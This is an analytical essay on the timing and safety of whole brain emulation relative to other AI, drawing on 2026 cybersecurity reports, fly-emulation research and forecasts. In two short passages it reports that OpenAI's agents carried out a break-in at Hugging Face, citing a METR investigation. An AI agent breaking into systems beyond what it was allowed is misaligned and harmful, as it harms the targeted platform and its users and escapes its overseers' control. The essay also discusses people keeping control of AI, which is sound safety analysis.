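The evidence from 2026 is about today's software, not emulations, but it helps in judging whether computer insecurity is avoidable. In September, attackers seemed to have the better prospects. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI tool crashes a target's system, while a defender has to keep the system running. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

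Soon afterwards, on 24 November, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September, as Martin reports. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals. Emulation might well change their goals too, since it would make computing time much more valuable. Some attacks now begin without a person choosing the target. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

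Most of the weaknesses, however, were familiar. The NCSC said that none of those attacked in the November cases were new. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), it also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. This is good evidence that much present insecurity is avoidable, though avoidable weaknesses still let thieves into data centres. It is weaker evidence that organisations will fix them, since many have known what to do for years and haven't done it.

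The cryptographic news is more worrying, because good practice can't make up for a broken cipher. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both are withholding their methods, which fits Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning about openness, because publishing an attack is most dangerous while people still rely on the systems it breaks.

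Better encryption standards protect only the data encrypted with them. A thief can store an encrypted file and wait until someone finds a way to read it. After an ordinary breach, the victim can change a password or cancel a card. Someone whose brain scan leaked would have no similar way to make the copy useless, and it would remain valuable for as long as anyone wanted that person's skills. Encryption for emulations would have to last for decades, and people would have to adopt it before storing the first scans.

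Machine-checked software is the best reason for optimism about defence. Programmers write a precise specification and a proof that the code meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Researchers in Australia did this in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel of roughly 9,000 lines. The proof took about twenty person-years, far too long for most software. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the labour required should fall steeply. But the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, and it does not rule out leaks through timing. Eckersley wanted engineers to solve these problems by rebuilding the hardware.

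On this evidence, secure computers look achievable, but attackers may have the advantage for years while owners replace old systems. Emulation would be more dangerous if it arrived during those years than afterwards. That is a reason to want it later, but it has to be weighed against the growing hardware overhang.

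## Whether other AI comes first, and what that changes

The choice between early and late emulation looks different if another kind of AI learns to do people's jobs first. In their abstract, Eckersley and Sandberg do not address whether emulation should come before or after de novo AI, which engineers design or train without copying a brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the safety of emulation and de novo AI with that of neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's principles but does not copy any particular person's brain. Whichever arrives first will affect how quickly and carefully people develop the others.

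### Emulated people as AI researchers

The main argument for developing emulation first is that emulated people could then build more advanced AI with more care. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines an arms race in which one project is four years ahead. If that project got emulation first and ran its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. Computers would also seem slower to them, so they could keep a closer watch on the AI programs they were testing.

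A smaller speed-up gives a smaller advantage. At five times human speed, roughly the limit for present chips, a four-year lead amounts to twenty years of work and a three-month lead to fifteen months. Extra copies would help with tasks that researchers can divide up, but not with tasks where each step has to wait for the previous one.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses reasons people might trust emulations with this job, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, adapts them in its profile of the field. An emulation would probably start out with human motives, and people have long experience of understanding human minds. Progress should be easier to predict, because researchers would very likely emulate a roundworm before a person.

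Human motives bring both benefits and risks, since people can be selfish and cruel, and even good motives might not survive in such a strange environment. An emulation would also need to be an accurate copy to keep those motives. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all change how people feel and learn, so an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might behave like someone who has been on medication for years. People understand each other mostly through what they say and do. Engineers could read every number inside an emulation, as they can inside an AI model, but they have spent far more effort on interpreting and correcting AI models. The argument from predictability is stronger, but it fails if the last step needed for emulation is a discovery about learning that applies to every brain at once.

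Salamon doesn't think a world of emulations would stay as it was. Emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones, so more advanced AI would follow unless something stopped the research for good. Bostrom worried about this too, because society would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the chance that emulation causes one, and b the chance that AI causes one later, with emulations helping to make it safe. Putting emulation first reduces the total risk only if

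e + (1 − e)b < a

If emulations would cut AI risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, emulation's own risk has to be below about 11 percent for the total risk to fall. Salamon guessed that emulation would improve the odds, but was least sure whether anyone could make it come first.

### What AI developers could take from brain research

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection. It argues that a finished human emulation would help greatly against dangerous AI, but that the research leading up to it would be harmful. Researchers would first learn to emulate parts of a brain, such as the way a single neuron changes over weeks, and AI developers could use those parts without the rest of the person. The essay puts the harmful range at 5 to 95 percent of the way to a full emulation, which is where it expects most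 successful programmes to end up. It names Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, as a likely user of this research. One neuroscientist there hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

Bostrom had a similar worry about neuromorphic AI, which he considered less safe than other kinds. This is probably because it could have much of the brain's ability but lack whatever makes most people care about each other, and its builders might not fully understand its design. Salamon grants that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation.

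Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene considered this objection and thought it could be overstated. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research would not necessarily produce advances that help AI, because it need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. The essay argues that nobody could complete an emulation that way, because researchers would need partial models to test their work, and a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. The author is slightly less worried about connectomics, which needn't reveal how the brain learns.

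The essay is probably right that pure copying won't be enough. It quotes Zanichelli and colleagues, who say that recordings of single cells throughout a human brain will likely stay "permanently out of reach". Researchers would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, adjusting the model until it behaved correctly. The result might act like a person for thirty seconds, then gradually stop doing so as its artificial learning rules took effect. That undermines Bostrom's first reason for trusting emulations, because the filled-in parts would not be copied from a human.

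It is less clear that leaks would speed up AI by much. The author believes that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and AI has advanced very quickly without it. The objection matters most if AI stalls because it lacks something that brains have, such as the ability to learn from little experience. If AI reaches human level anyway, much less useful knowledge will remain that could leak.

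Anyone who accepts the objection has a new reason to reject open development. Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness depends on whether thieves can steal scans and computers, but a published learning rule could help AI developers even if every computer were secure. At a 2023 meeting in Oxfordshire, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart stressed the need to keep some technical insights confidential (Foresight Institute, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023). The essay's author doubts that a project big enough to succeed could keep its secrets.

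### Forecasts of the order

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with expertise in areas such as digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median estimates were 50 percent for machine learning, 15 percent for brain simulation, and 20 percent that no such system would ever exist. Respondents also rated brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, at 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning. Their low estimate for brain simulation coming first therefore seems to be mostly about timing. Some pointed to projects that had failed to deliver, and expected emulation only in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

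The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. The question was also about experience rather than ability, and AI could do most office work without having any experiences. If anything, then, the survey understates the chance that AI becomes economically important first.

Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human estimate is also for a generic composite, not a particular person.

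Some people have hoped for emulation much sooner. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, after a scan costing less than $100 million. Three and a half years later, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Sandberg called his talk there "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" He was optimistic about collaboration between disciplines but cautious about the difficulties. According to Foresight Institute, emulation could make AI safer only if AGI was not very close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up a lot, and rushing didn't create other dangers.

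The first of those conditions looks doubtful in December 2026. AI agents already carry out long tasks without supervision, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and AI systems write long machine-checked proofs. The most advanced emulation projects are still working on insects and worms.

### What the worm and fly models can do

Forty years after biologists published the roundworm's connectome, nobody has a complete working emulation of the animal. One difficulty is that movement makes its neurons harder to record. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of them when researchers hold the worm in place, and less than a third when it crawls freely. The connectome may also miss many of the signals between neurons. Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that only about 1 percent of worm neuron pairs with correlated activity have a synapse between them. Neurons can be correlated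 because they share an input, so this doesn't prove that most signals bypass synapses, but it is a reason for caution about predicting behaviour from a connectome alone.

Fruit flies have produced more impressive results. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

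1. Events in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. A model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections works out which other neurons fire.
3. The program reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

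The brain model produces the commands, but separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's team used only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The visual neurons fire but barely influence what the virtual fly does, so the company calls them somewhat "decorative". The virtual fly can't flee from a threat. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

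Other neuroscientists doubted that the walking showed much about the brain model. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the connection by trial and error until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who thinks that even a random network might produce a walking fly if researchers attached it to the body in this way. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests replacing the connectome with random connections to see whether the behaviour survives. Outsiders couldn't easily run that test on Eon's fly, because the company had not released the part that connects brain and body. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the fly was not a "full blown copy".

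This criticism applies strongly to the walking but less to the feeding and grooming. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues had already reproduced parts of those two behaviours without a body, using a model of the fly brain's real wiring, and the model's activity matched recordings from living flies reasonably well. But most of the model brain was silent during the feeding test. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that every neuron in the model had the same electrical properties, and that a single constant set the scale of every connection.

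Better data arrived in September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so a model could use the fly's own motor wiring instead of hand-tuned controls. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The fly in one rhythm game had learned a single song and hardly used its eyes.

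The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and the main American mapping programme aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon's schedule isn't credible unless the company means something much looser by "emulate".

### Expensive workers in a world of cheap ones

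Arriving second would matter less if emulations were much better or cheaper than AI. Jacob Cannell argued at the 2023 workshop that emulation makes economic sense only if its total cost is no higher than AGI's. At the chip prices used earlier, an hour of emulated work costs at least $8,000, about 40 times the $200 a senior professional might charge. If one copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model.

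Engineers might compress emulations a great deal, because much of the brain's activity is irrelevant to office work and a smaller network could perhaps learn to reproduce the rest. But they can compress AI as well, without having to preserve anyone's personality. Emulations would therefore need a use that requires a human mind. The use usually suggested is supervising AI, which biological people can also do, for far less money and without having their brains destroyed first.

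The best remaining case for emulation as a safety measure is a world in which governments halt AI development, and emulated researchers use the pause to make AI safe. Even then, money spent on emulation today might not help much. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months to develop. If earlier research saves Δ months, the chance that emulations arrive in time rises by

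e<sup>−h(T−Δ)</sup> − e<sup>−hT</sup>

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With T at 12 months and h at one in twelve, saving a week adds less than one percentage point, while saving three months adds about ten. Three months would be worth a lot, but AI researchers working during the pause would probably redo most of the earlier work faster and better.

### Emulations built by AI

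If AI comes first, employers will be able to copy AI workers before they can copy human ones. Hanson's wage argument would apply to the AI workers at once, and their hardware would cost less than any emulation's, so pay for desk work could collapse before anybody had scanned a brain. Computing time would become worth stealing just as early. A state would have the same reason to capture its rival's data centres whether they held emulated weapons designers or artificial ones. Eckersley and Sandberg's question about property rights in CPU cycles would need an answer sooner than their paper implies.

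AI might then build emulations quickly. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AGI could produce them as a step towards safer AI. It could trace neurons and design experiments far faster than people do, but it couldn't speed up the chemistry. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they learn. Preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. A careful team would also want to succeed with a mouse before destroying a human brain. Scanning the human brain would then take a year with 16,000 fast microscopes, or a month with twelve times as many. Even if everything worked the first time, these steps would take about six months, and a year or more is likelier. Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply through dozens of interdependent steps.

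Computing power could grow enormously even if emulation arrived only a year or two after AGI. In the earlier illustration, the world's chips could run 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026, and the number doubled every year. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030 and emulation two years later, they could run 128,000. If AI workers made the economy double every month, as Hanson expects copyable workers to do, and chip production kept up, a one-year delay would multiply the number by about 4,000. AI might also find a way to run an emulation on 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is a ten-thousandth of Schons's estimate and the bottom of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues quote. Emulations would then arrive suddenly on fast computers, which Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid. Funding emulation now is unlikely to prevent this, because the research would have to overtake AI.

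Even if there is room for millions of emulations, nobody may run them, because owners would give their chips to whatever earned the most, which would usually be AI. Cannell named two motives for emulation, to provide workers and to let people live on after death. AI would remove most of the first motive but not the second, and a ruler or company might still want copies of loyal people. Those copies would have little bargaining power, since employers wouldn't need their labour, and whoever owned the hardware could keep as many of them captive as it would hold.

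If other AI comes first, the danger of brain emulation depends on whether people still control that AI. If they do, they could use it to repair software and redesign chips before the first emulation runs, and legislatures could decide in advance who may make copies and what rights the copies have. If they have lost control, they would have no say in how anyone uses emulations.
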